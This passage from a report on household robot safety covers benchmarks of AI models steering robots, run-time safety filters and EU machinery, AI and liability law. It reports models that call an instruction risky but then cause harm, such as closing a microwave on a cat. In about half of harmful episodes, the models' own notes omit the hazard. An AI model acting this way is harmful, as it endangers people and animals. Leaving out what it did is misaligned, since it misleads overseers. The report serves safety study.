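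These results are over a year old, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Jindal and colleagues also showed that training can partly reduce the weakness. After extra training on only 200 examples, a robotics model broke fewer limits than any of the major models. However, the benchmark only tests answers to questions, and a model that answers correctly may still act dangerously.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini Robotics 2 moved closer to testing actions. The system includes a planning model, ER 2, which breaks a chore into steps, and an action model that turns each step into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe steps, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

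In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported that ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It also stopped a humanoid when someone came close and restarted it only once the area was clear. This is useful, but Hansen and Xu do not state how many times they tried it, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. In its model card, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate safety report for the new evaluations.

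Two of Hansen and Xu's performance figures also matter for safety. ER 2 was 57.4% accurate at judging how far a task had progressed on a five-level scale. Its average error in finding the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, was 0.96 seconds, and a robot that stops pouring a second late can scald the person holding the cup.

Google DeepMind also offers less than a robot maker needs. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 stops for people, but adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company has not tested its models on every make of robot, and it makes users responsible for operating them safely. But under ISO's guidance, the manufacturer is responsible for the robot's decisions, even if another company trained the network.

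### An independent test

The most informative independent test comes from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm at a table in 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones. The hazards were chosen from safety standards and insurance surveys, and cover fire, hot objects, collisions, electricity, poisoning and damage to property. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the robot could avoid harm only by not carrying them out.

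The researchers tested 20 controllers. Twelve were general AI models that took camera images as input and called simple movement tools, such as "pick" and "place". The other eight were vision-language-action models, a type of learned policy. The researchers ran each general model through 273 hazardous episodes, using three wordings of the instruction for each scene.

| Controller | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
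|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| π0.5, a learned policy | Not applicable | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 with extra training on harmless tasks | Not applicable | 0% | 34.6% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot neither caused harm nor refused on safety grounds, usually because it could not do the task. Clumsiness explains much of π0.5's apparently good result. When the researchers trained π0.5 to do the chores better, it also caused more harm. A version that another team had trained for safety still caused harm in 20.9% of episodes.

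The gap between the first two columns of figures shows why a written exam cannot replace a test of behaviour. When asked, GPT-6 Astra said it would be risky to close a microwave door with a cat in the way. When it controlled the robot in the same scene, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but then closed the door and hit the cat.

Chang and colleagues found that the general models caused harm in 49.7% of episodes when only the picture revealed the danger, compared with 25.2% when the original instruction made it obvious. Poisoning had the highest rate, at 61.1%. An example is putting a closed medicine bottle beside a baby, which looks like tidying up. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in the short notes it wrote after acting.

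These figures are a poor guide to accident rates. The simulator had no real heat, fire or poison, so "harm" meant that the robot had created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The researchers ran models with adjustable reasoning at a low setting and did not mention safety in the instructions. A company selling a robot would presumably allow more reasoning and include safety instructions. One reminder that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, a worthwhile improvement, but the rate was still high.

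The harm rate also applies only once the robot is in a hazardous situation. Suppose a robot works 1,000 hours a year and encounters one such situation. With Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 23.8%, it would create about 238 dangerous arrangements per million hours. Reducing this to one per million hours would require the model to cause harm in only one of every 1,000 hazardous situations. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, showing that would take about 3,000 representative scenes in a row without harm, compared with the 91 in this benchmark.

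Other tests suggest that success at a task is a poor guide to safety. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of simulated episodes on a benchmark called SafeVLA-Bench. For example, a robot can put a coffee pot on the burner but knock something over on the way. The same review mentions that researchers stopped evaluating a model on a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

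### Could a company make the case anyway?

Optimists can reply that no complex product comes with a list of everything that might go wrong. Regulators do not ask carmakers to predict every journey. On this view, the robot industry should gather several kinds of evidence instead of waiting for one perfect test.

One proposal is to certify how a company develops its robots. Assessors would check how it collects training data, tests each new version and investigates complaints. The certificate could remain valid after an update, as long as the company kept following the same process.

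*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* offers some support for this. It assessed two cleaning robots and a library assistant at six on-site evaluations. No fixed set of measurements suited all three machines, but a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measurements did, with safety as a mandatory part. However, a careful company can still produce a dangerous robot, so certifying the process cannot replace testing the robot.

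Limiting the tasks at launch is more promising because it restores the list that the risk assessment needs. With only 20 soft objects, ten places to put them and the five kinds of bystander, there are 1,000 combinations, which an engineer could review in about 17 hours. The company could then add chores one at a time. But it should not rely on the model to refuse other tasks, because even the best models in the CISPA test refused fewer than three-quarters of hazardous instructions. Customers would also get a much less capable robot than the advertisements suggest.

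Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, proposed a detailed version of this idea for the company Wybe Labs. Each permission would cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot that learns on site would be allowed less autonomy than one whose software stays fixed, and evidence from a care home would not count towards permission in a private household. These rules are sensible, but nobody has tested the scheme.

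Its numbers are less convincing. As an illustration, Eide and Holt suggest that a robot in an institution could earn more lasting permission after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. But even 400 hours without an intervention would show only that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. The robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that it met the limit. For injuries, 400 hours without one are compatible with a rate of up to 7,500 per million hours.

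A fleet can provide much more evidence. A company with 100,000 robots could send an update to 1,000 of them first. If each worked 1,000 hours a year, the company would have about 19,000 hours of data after a week. If nothing went wrong in that time, it could rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 6,400 hours. This would catch an update that made the robots much worse, but not one that caused a rare fatal mistake. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can give an earlier warning. The company would still have to show that fewer near misses meant fewer injuries.

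A safety case can bring all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. One for a household robot could be modelled on UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It might start with the claim that the robot will not scald a child. The company could support this by showing that the robot cannot operate the cooker or kettle, that a heat sensor makes it refuse hot containers, and that it passed tests with disguised ones. An independent assessor would then look for gaps, such as whether the sensor would miss hot soup in a bowl that is cool on the outside.

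UL 4600 also requires companies to monitor whether the assumptions in their safety case are true once the product is in use. If the case assumes that robots won't pick up hot bowls and they keep doing so, the case is wrong even if nobody has been burned. Ongoing monitoring suits a changing product much better than a single test before sale.

The standard sets no numerical pass mark, though, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence. Self-driving car companies could also begin with trained safety drivers on selected streets. A household robot may have a remote operator, but someone watching through a camera may not be able to stop it as quickly as a driver can brake.

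On present evidence, nobody can show that the decisions of a robot that attempts whatever its owner asks come close to meeting the PL d benchmark. A company could make a serious case that its robot is safe for a short list of chores in homes similar to those where it has tested the robot. To extend that case to families with small children, it would need many hours of data from such families, including recordings of near misses, and parents would have to decide whether to let the company keep those recordings.

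## Can a separate safety system contain a learned controller?

A company might be able to leave its learned policy uncertified and instead certify a simpler system that checks every command before it reaches the motors, and slows, stops or redirects the robot when necessary. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and it is the strongest engineering answer to the lack of evidence that learned policies are safe.

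Fighter aircraft already use a separate safety system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only the aircraft's predicted path, a digital terrain map and one well-tested manoeuvre, and had no information about the pilot's condition.

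A learned policy can take the pilot's place in this design, because the safety system works the same way whatever is steering.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as possible. It has three ingredients:

1. **A model of the robot.** Equations predict how the robot's position and speed will change after a given command.
2. **A set of safe states.** A state is safe only if the robot can still avoid harm from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot avoid doing so.
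3. **The smallest correction.** If a command would take the robot out of the safe set, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not.

Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling towards the top of a staircase. If d is its distance from the edge, v its speed and a its strongest braking, it can stop in time as long as:

h = 2ad − v² ≥ 0

With 0.2 metres left to stop and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the fastest safe speed is √0.4, or about 0.63 metres per second. The filter reduces a command of 0.8 from the policy to 0.63, but leaves a command of 0.5 unchanged. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the limit falls to 0.4 metres per second.

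Many filters apply the same idea to an arm by choosing the command u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_policy is the command from the policy, h is a safety margin, which engineers call a control barrier function, and α sets how cautious the filter is. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller. If h is the hand's distance from a forbidden area and α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second from 30 centimetres away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The condition does not restrict movement away from the area.

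### How a backup controller works

Other systems switch between the learned policy and a simple backup, such as braking and then holding still. One common version works like this:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The safety system predicts what would happen if the robot followed the policy for one short step and then used the backup.
3. If the whole predicted path is safe and ends in a state the robot can hold, the robot carries out the step.
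4. If not, the robot uses the backup, which the system already found to be safe from this position in the previous check.

The robot therefore takes each step only when it has a tested fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that such checks can even replace advance verification of the backup controller. A designer could then use a sophisticated backup, including another neural network, as long as the checks are reliable.

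These systems can be too cautious. For example, a robot might be moving quickly along a path that curves safely past a person, when braking would carry it straight into them. The system would intervene even though the policy's path was safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to the test, which checks whether the backup would work rather than whether the policy would. A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by also checking whether the robot could safely switch to the backup later.

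### What this preserves from the standards

A laboratory can test limits on speed, force and space however the policy behaves. It could replace the policy with a program that sends the worst commands its engineers can devise, such as driving at full speed towards a crash dummy. If the robot stays within its limits, the result should also apply to later policies, provided the company has not changed the filter, the sensors or the robot's body. Hobbs and colleagues likewise note that engineers don't have to repeat formal verification each time the main controller changes.

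A separate safety filter that changes slowly is a major advantage for a consensus standard. A committee that takes years to agree on a text can write requirements for such a filter, though it cannot keep up with learned policies. Most of the safety functions in ISO 13482, such as stopping and speed control, already suit this approach.

There is some evidence that a separate safety system can contain a learned robot controller. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) put a safety layer under a policy that played air hockey, and the layer kept the robot from colliding with its surroundings without any extra safety training. An air hockey table is an easy case, though, because its edges never move.

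A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and measurements behind it. If the robot is carrying a heavy load or its brakes have worn, it may need more distance to stop than the equations predict. According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, a correction the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no answer. Stopping may not be a reliable fallback for a two-legged robot.

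False alarms matter too. The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A family may likewise switch off a safety system that stops their robot every time the cat walks past.

### A lamp, a cord and a pitcher

The F-16 system guards against only one hazard, hitting the ground, and it has a map of the terrain. A home robot's safety system would have no equivalent map of everything that can go wrong in a living room.

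In October 2026, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the difficulty with an example in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm keeps well clear of the pitcher, so a collision filter would not intervene. As the lamp moves, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher to the floor.

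A force limit would not help much either, because any limit that lets the robot lift a 2-kilogram lamp also lets it pull a 1.5-kilogram pitcher off a table. Lifting the lamp takes about 20 newtons, but dragging the pitcher across a smooth table might take only 4 or 5.

Tsai and colleagues use "open-world safety" to mean that a robot keeps people, animals and property safe in situations its developers did not anticipate, even when it cannot finish its task. They describe three ways to lose this protection.

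The filter enforces the wrong boundary if the robot misreads the context, for example by recognising the lamp and the pitcher but missing the connection between them. If the robot cannot see where the cord goes, it should look from another angle or ask.

A robot can forget a hazard left over from an earlier task. For example, suppose it wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. When it later has to wipe a pale chair, the folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may even list it as clean, but there is still paint inside. A restriction on using the cloth should therefore last until the robot has checked the cloth itself, whatever other tasks come in between.

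A robot may detect a danger only after every available response has become harmful. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki in which a robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. With hot soup, the slower stop could prevent a scald, but the robot has to start stopping earlier, so it has to detect that the bowl is full.

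Tsai and colleagues ran no new trials. The lamp and the cloth are thought experiments, which show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. But the lamp example is convincing because every component in it can work as designed.

The paper is also useful to standards committees because it turns the examples into tests. A laboratory could change only the route of the cord, keeping the lamp, pitcher and instruction the same. A robot that passes only when the cord is loose has not dealt with the hazard. The laboratory could also give the robot identical-looking cloths with different histories and measure how much washable paint ends up on white fabric.

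Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that better robots might solve these problems without separate safety work, but they reply that a robot at the limit of its abilities can still act safely. A robot that cannot work out how to deliver a hot drink can still put it down away from people, and a test should count that as a safe result.

### Filters that use meaning as well as geometry

Some researchers have tried to give filters the missing context. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to write rules about the object in the robot's hand. The rules let a robot arm carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. The system turned "above the laptop" into a forbidden volume of space, and a barrier filter checked the commands 45 times a second to keep the hand out of it.

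People steered the arm by remote control through eight combinations of scene and object, five times each. The table gives the average share of time in which the arm broke at least one rule in five of these combinations:

| Scene and object held | No filter | Geometry only | Geometry and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
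| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The geometric filter was enough for the sponge but not for the water. The researchers also tested learned policies on five kitchen tasks. In those tests, the full filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

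The zeros mean that the arm followed the rules the system had written for itself, but they don't show whether those rules were the right ones. On a test set of more than 50 rules, GPT-4o found 99% of those the researchers had listed, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were on their list. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well enough on that same data, so the scores are probably too high. Neither score accounts for hazards that both the researchers and the model missed.

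Conditions were also easier than in a home. Nothing in the scene moved except the robot and what it held, and the system built its map beforehand from 50 to 200 images. The filter treated keeping the cup upright as a strong preference, because a strict limit could have left it with no permissible command.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on robots that move around unfamiliar places. Its system, CORE, uses a model to write rules from camera images, such as "stay away from the area around the wet floor sign". A second model finds the sign in the image, the system marks the area on a map, and a barrier filter keeps the robot out of it.

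The researchers ran CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with desks, people and hazard signs. They used three tasks in which the planned route was safe and three in which it was not, and repeated each five times. CORE handled 26 of the 30 trials correctly. A filter that only avoided obstacles let the robot finish all 30 routes, including the 15 unsafe ones.

All four of CORE's failures came from the learned models that determine what its barrier filter enforces, not from the filter itself. In one, the model wrote a rule so strict that it blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system failed to identify something correctly or put the boundary in the wrong place.

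In simulation, the robot avoided danger in only 5 of 30 unsafe runs when a language model wrote the safety rules before the robot had seen the building. It avoided danger in 28 when CORE wrote the rules from what the camera showed. A safety engineer who had visited the building would presumably have written better rules in advance, but a manufacturer cannot visit every home.

CORE is still far from what a safety function requires. Its model took 4.1 seconds to interpret an image, and a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers about 3.3 metres in that time. In some simulated runs, CORE produced the correct rule too late. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but identified unsafe areas correctly in only 67% of test images, compared with 85% for the larger model.

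Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated that the robot was guaranteed to complete at least 90% of its journeys safely, if their estimate of the model's accuracy was right. A household robot that makes 20 trips a day could meet that guarantee with two unsafe trips a day. Newer models should be faster and more accurate than those in either experiment, but the improvement would have to be enormous to approach the failure rates required for functional safety.

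### Does the safety layer have to be as capable as the robot?

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain why safety rules based on meaning are much harder to specify than rules based on geometry. Traditional physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of dangerous states. Common-sense rules, such as not giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or not leaving a blanket on a heater, have no such precise definition, and nobody could list them all.

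The harm can also come much later. A robot may put a blanket on a heater using slow, gentle movements, well away from people, and the blanket may catch fire after the robot has left the room. A motion filter typically checks only a few seconds ahead.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a safety layer for a general-purpose robot may have to be a "safety generalist" too. This undermines the original plan of certifying something simpler than the policy. They add that hardware limits what any software can do, since a robot without a smell sensor, for example, cannot detect the smell of spoiled milk.

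*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "decision gate", which checks whether a plan makes sense, and an "action gate", which enforces physical limits on each movement. The robot's main model cannot bypass either gate, and engineers can test and update them separately.

The paper's best example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. If the gates work together, the action gate can instead slow the robot, increase its distance from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and send it to a more distant worktop. These distances are illustrative, and a narrow kitchen may have no route that stays a metre from the child.

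The case for an action gate that the policy cannot bypass is very strong. The case for the decision gate depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the robot's main model. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous plans get past both, but if they always miss the same plans, 10% still do. Kim and colleagues admit that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, so nobody can assume their errors are independent. They also note that a large model may be too slow, and suggest that the action gate move the robot cautiously while it waits for the model.

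### Which hazards can a certifiable layer handle now?

Whether a separate safety system can contain a learned controller depends on what the safety system has to measure. Engineers can already certify a safety function that depends on speed, force or distance. But if the function depends on what an object is or what someone might do with it, a learned model has to provide that information, which makes the model part of the safety function.

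| Hazard | What the safety layer has to establish | Possible without learned perception? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves too fast | Speed of its wheels and joints | Yes |
| The arm pushes too hard | Force at the joints or skin | Yes, but suitable limits for children are missing |
| The robot rolls off the stairs | Distance to the edge | Yes, with sensors that face the floor |
| The robot runs into someone | Whether anything is in its way | Largely, if the sensors cover the whole body |
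| The robot hands over something hot | Temperature of what it is holding | Partly, because a cool bowl can contain hot soup |
| The robot leaves pills near a baby | What the object is and who can reach it | No |
| A cord pulls down a pitcher | What is attached to what | No |
| The robot reuses a dirty cloth | What happened earlier and whether cleaning worked | No |

Designers can move some hazards up the table by assuming the worst. A robot that treats every obstacle as a child does not have to recognise children, and one that treats every cup as full of scalding liquid can carry them all slowly, upright and far from people. These robots would be slower and more irritating to use than advertised, but an inspector could test them with ordinary instruments.

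A safety system cannot handle the hazards at the bottom by assuming the worst. A robot that treated every object as tied to every other could not move anything, and one that treated every small item as poison could not tidy a child's bedroom. A manufacturer can remove particular dangers, for instance with a locked medicine cabinet, or limit the robot to soft objects. But if a robot handles whatever its owner points at, preventing these accidents depends on how well a learned model interprets the room, and no one yet knows how to assign that model a performance level.

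## Does the law make manufacturers follow the standards?

The law generally does not require manufacturers to follow the standards. A company can sell a household robot in the European Union or the United States without following ISO 13482. Following the standard can still help the company persuade a regulator that the robot is safe, or defend itself in court after an injury. How much it helps depends on the country and, in the EU, on whether the robot legally counts as machinery.

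### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its essential health and safety requirements are mandatory, but they mostly set aims and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. The manufacturer assesses the machine against these requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance.

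If a company follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

The checks before sale depend on whether the product appears in Annex I, a list of higher-risk categories:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
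| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer, whether or not it follows a harmonised standard |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Household robots are not a category in Annex I, so their makers can normally assess the robots themselves instead of using a notified body, even if they do not follow ISO 13482.

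Learned safety functions are an important exception. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* includes in Part A safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the same rule applies to such systems when they are built into a robot.

A learned camera system may need independent assessment if the robot relies on it to recognise a child and stop, but the policy that folds the towels may not, because folding towels is not a safety function. This encourages companies to use simple, testable sensors for safety, but it leaves most of the robot's decisions outside the independent check. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stays fixed between company updates because, as Mahler notes, the Regulation does not specify how the behaviour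 has to evolve.

### Is a household robot a machine?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not cover "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. If a Wi-Fi robot that vacuums, folds laundry and loads the dishwasher also counts as a household appliance, the regulation does not apply to it.

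The Regulation does not define "household appliance". The Commission's guide to the old directive lists washing, cleaning and cooking as typical household functions, but treats electric garden machinery as machinery. That distinction explains why a robot mower has a machinery standard. It is less helpful for a humanoid, because housework sounds like an appliance's function but helping someone out of a chair does not.

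The manufacturer would still have to meet the safety objectives of the Radio Equipment Directive, but it could assess the robot's physical safety itself. The special check on self-evolving safety components would not apply, nor would any presumption of conformity that ISO 13482 provides under machinery law. A robot sold to a care home could fall under stricter rules than one sold to a family with a baby for the same chores.

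The definition of machinery is also an awkward fit. It refers to parts joined "for a specific application", and a robot sold to do whatever its owner needs has no obvious single application. Mahler nevertheless argues that robots will normally meet the definition.

### Rules for robots that learn

If a household robot does count as machinery, several of the new requirements are directly relevant to learned policies. Mahler describes four of them:

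- The robot must not act beyond its defined "task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct or interrupt its actions.
- Certain data about its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.
- It must respond to people appropriately and tell its operator what it is going to do and why.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet for a general-purpose robot, because the manufacturer again has to state an intended use without listing tasks. Mahler points out that users choose many of a robot's tasks and change them often, but leaves the details to future standards. A standards committee will therefore have to decide how broadly a task can be described and still limit the robot's use.

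The Regulation also covers psychological stress from working or living near a machine. Mahler's example is a tall robot that intimidates children, patients or older people. Authorities can ask for the stored decision data to check compliance, but Mahler warns that injured people may have trouble getting it.

The law may treat software updates more lightly than their effects justify. Under the European Union's definition, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety in a way that requires new protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned update to a robot's learned policy could therefore change how it handles knives without being a substantial modification. The manufacturer would remain responsible for the robot, but the update would not automatically trigger the procedure for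 substantially modified machines.

The Commission could make independent assessment compulsory by adding household robots to Part A. It would have to find that they present a "serious inherent potential risk" and that at least one further condition applies, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Household robots with learned behaviour could plausibly meet both conditions. But the Commission must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and a robot that reaches homes at the end of 2026 will not have four years of data until the end of 2030. The Commission could use the uncertainty condition to act without waiting for many accidents.

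### Is ISO 13482 on the EU's list?

The 2014 edition became a European standard, EN ISO 13482:2014, without changes. According to the European annex in ISO's text, the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission appears to have done this in July 2014, under the old directive.

That listing will not carry over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) repealed the directive's entire list from 20 January 2027. It also added the 2025 editions of both industrial robot standards to the list for its last few months, but not a new edition of ISO 13482.

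The European Commission is preparing a separate list for the Machinery Regulation. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out the new and revised standards it wanted from the European standards bodies. The first list had still not appeared in April 2026, though the Commission told its machinery experts that publication was a priority (*Draft MEG meeting minutes*, 2026).

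The second edition of ISO 13482 could be included in the new list because ISO's draft is also going through European approval, but the Commission must first assess whether the text satisfies the Regulation. If neither edition is listed by 20 January, manufacturers can still use the standard, but they will lose the presumption of conformity that comes with listing.

The Commission can also accept only part of a standard. The *Summary list of harmonised standards* includes the standard for quad bikes with a restriction: following it gives no presumption of conformity for stability, foreseeable misuse or preventing uncontrolled movement. A company that followed the entire standard would still have to prove that its quad bike does not tip over too easily.

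A similar restriction might make sense for ISO 13482. The Machinery Regulation protects domestic animals "where appropriate", but the scope of the standard's draft second edition no longer mentions them. The Commission could also reasonably refuse to presume that a learned policy's decisions are safe, because the standard covers such decisions only briefly.

European Union law allows the Commission to write "common specifications" in place of a harmonised standard, but only in limited circumstances, such as when a requested standard is late and no suitable listing is expected within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. To write them, the Commission would still need the missing data on children's injuries and learned behaviour.

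### How does the AI Act treat machines?

Some robots with AI safety components originally fell under both the EU's AI Act and its machinery law. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap created "confusing and tangled requirements".

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

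KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was contentious. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. That is the legal intention, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out that the practical result will depend on what the Commission writes. EUROGIP also notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation yet.

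The deadline for the additional AI requirements falls more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. In the meantime, robots covered by the Regulation must still meet its existing rules on self-evolving behaviour. If the Commission lists suitable standards under the AI Act first, manufacturers can temporarily use those to obtain a presumption of conformity.

The amendments also narrow what counts as a "safety component". The European Union wrote in the explanatory text that AI intended only for convenience, automation or assistance does not perform a safety function. A household robot's chore policy seems to fit that description. But the legal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which could easily describe software that moves a strong arm near a child. Companies and regulators may disagree about which part of the text matters more.

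### What is the standard worth after an accident?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, so a company cannot escape liability by arguing that the robot's motors worked correctly and only its learned policy failed.

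Suppose a robot told to serve soup puts a scalding bowl in front of a two-year-old. The child's parents sue, and the manufacturer shows the court an ISO 13482 certificate. The certificate would help the manufacturer, but it would not settle the case. The court would decide whether the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and it can consider the certificate along with the needs of the people the robot was meant for and the effect of its ability to keep learning.

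The directive excuses a manufacturer for a defect caused by following legal requirements. A voluntary standard does not normally count as a legal requirement, because the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design. The manufacturer would have a much stronger defence if a law had required the dangerous design.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time, although member states can limit this defence. It would be difficult to use in the soup case, because ISO has warned manufacturers about wrong autonomous decisions since 2014, and the CISPA researchers have published tests in which AI models created burning and poisoning hazards. A company might not have predicted that particular incident, but it can hardly say that nobody knew robots could make this kind of mistake.

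The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. If the parents present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the robot violated a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of injury, but ignoring a voluntary standard is not enough by itself.

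Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates under their control. For a robot whose software changes every few months, this liability may be a stronger incentive than the original certificate. If an update makes the robot worse at recognising hot bowls, the company cannot defend itself simply by showing that the robot was safe on the day of sale.

Liability is limited as a safety system because it starts only after somebody has been hurt. Families may also find it hard to link a delayed accident to something the robot did earlier. Liability does little about a loss of privacy unless that loss causes medically recognised psychological harm or other damage the directive covers.

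### Can the public read the standard?

ISO sells its standards and prohibits copying them without permission, so an owner who wants to know what an ISO 13482 certificate covers may have to buy a technical document almost 90 pages long. Smaller manufacturers and consumer groups face the same cost, and usually need several related standards as well.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright. On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice annulled that refusal. It decided that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

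The ruling concerned access to documents held by an EU institution. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require ISO to publish its whole catalogue. The argument should extend to EN ISO 13482:2014 if the Commission has listed it, but it would not automatically extend to ISO drafts, unlisted standards or optional reports such as ISO/TR 23482-1. Someone could therefore obtain the requirements but still have to pay for the test methods.

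ISO and IEC have challenged the Commission in court over access to their standards. Their concern is reasonable because sales help pay for the system that produces them. But people should be able to read a document that affects their legal rights, and a committee that wants its standards to have legal force should expect to find another way to fund them.

### The United States acts after sale

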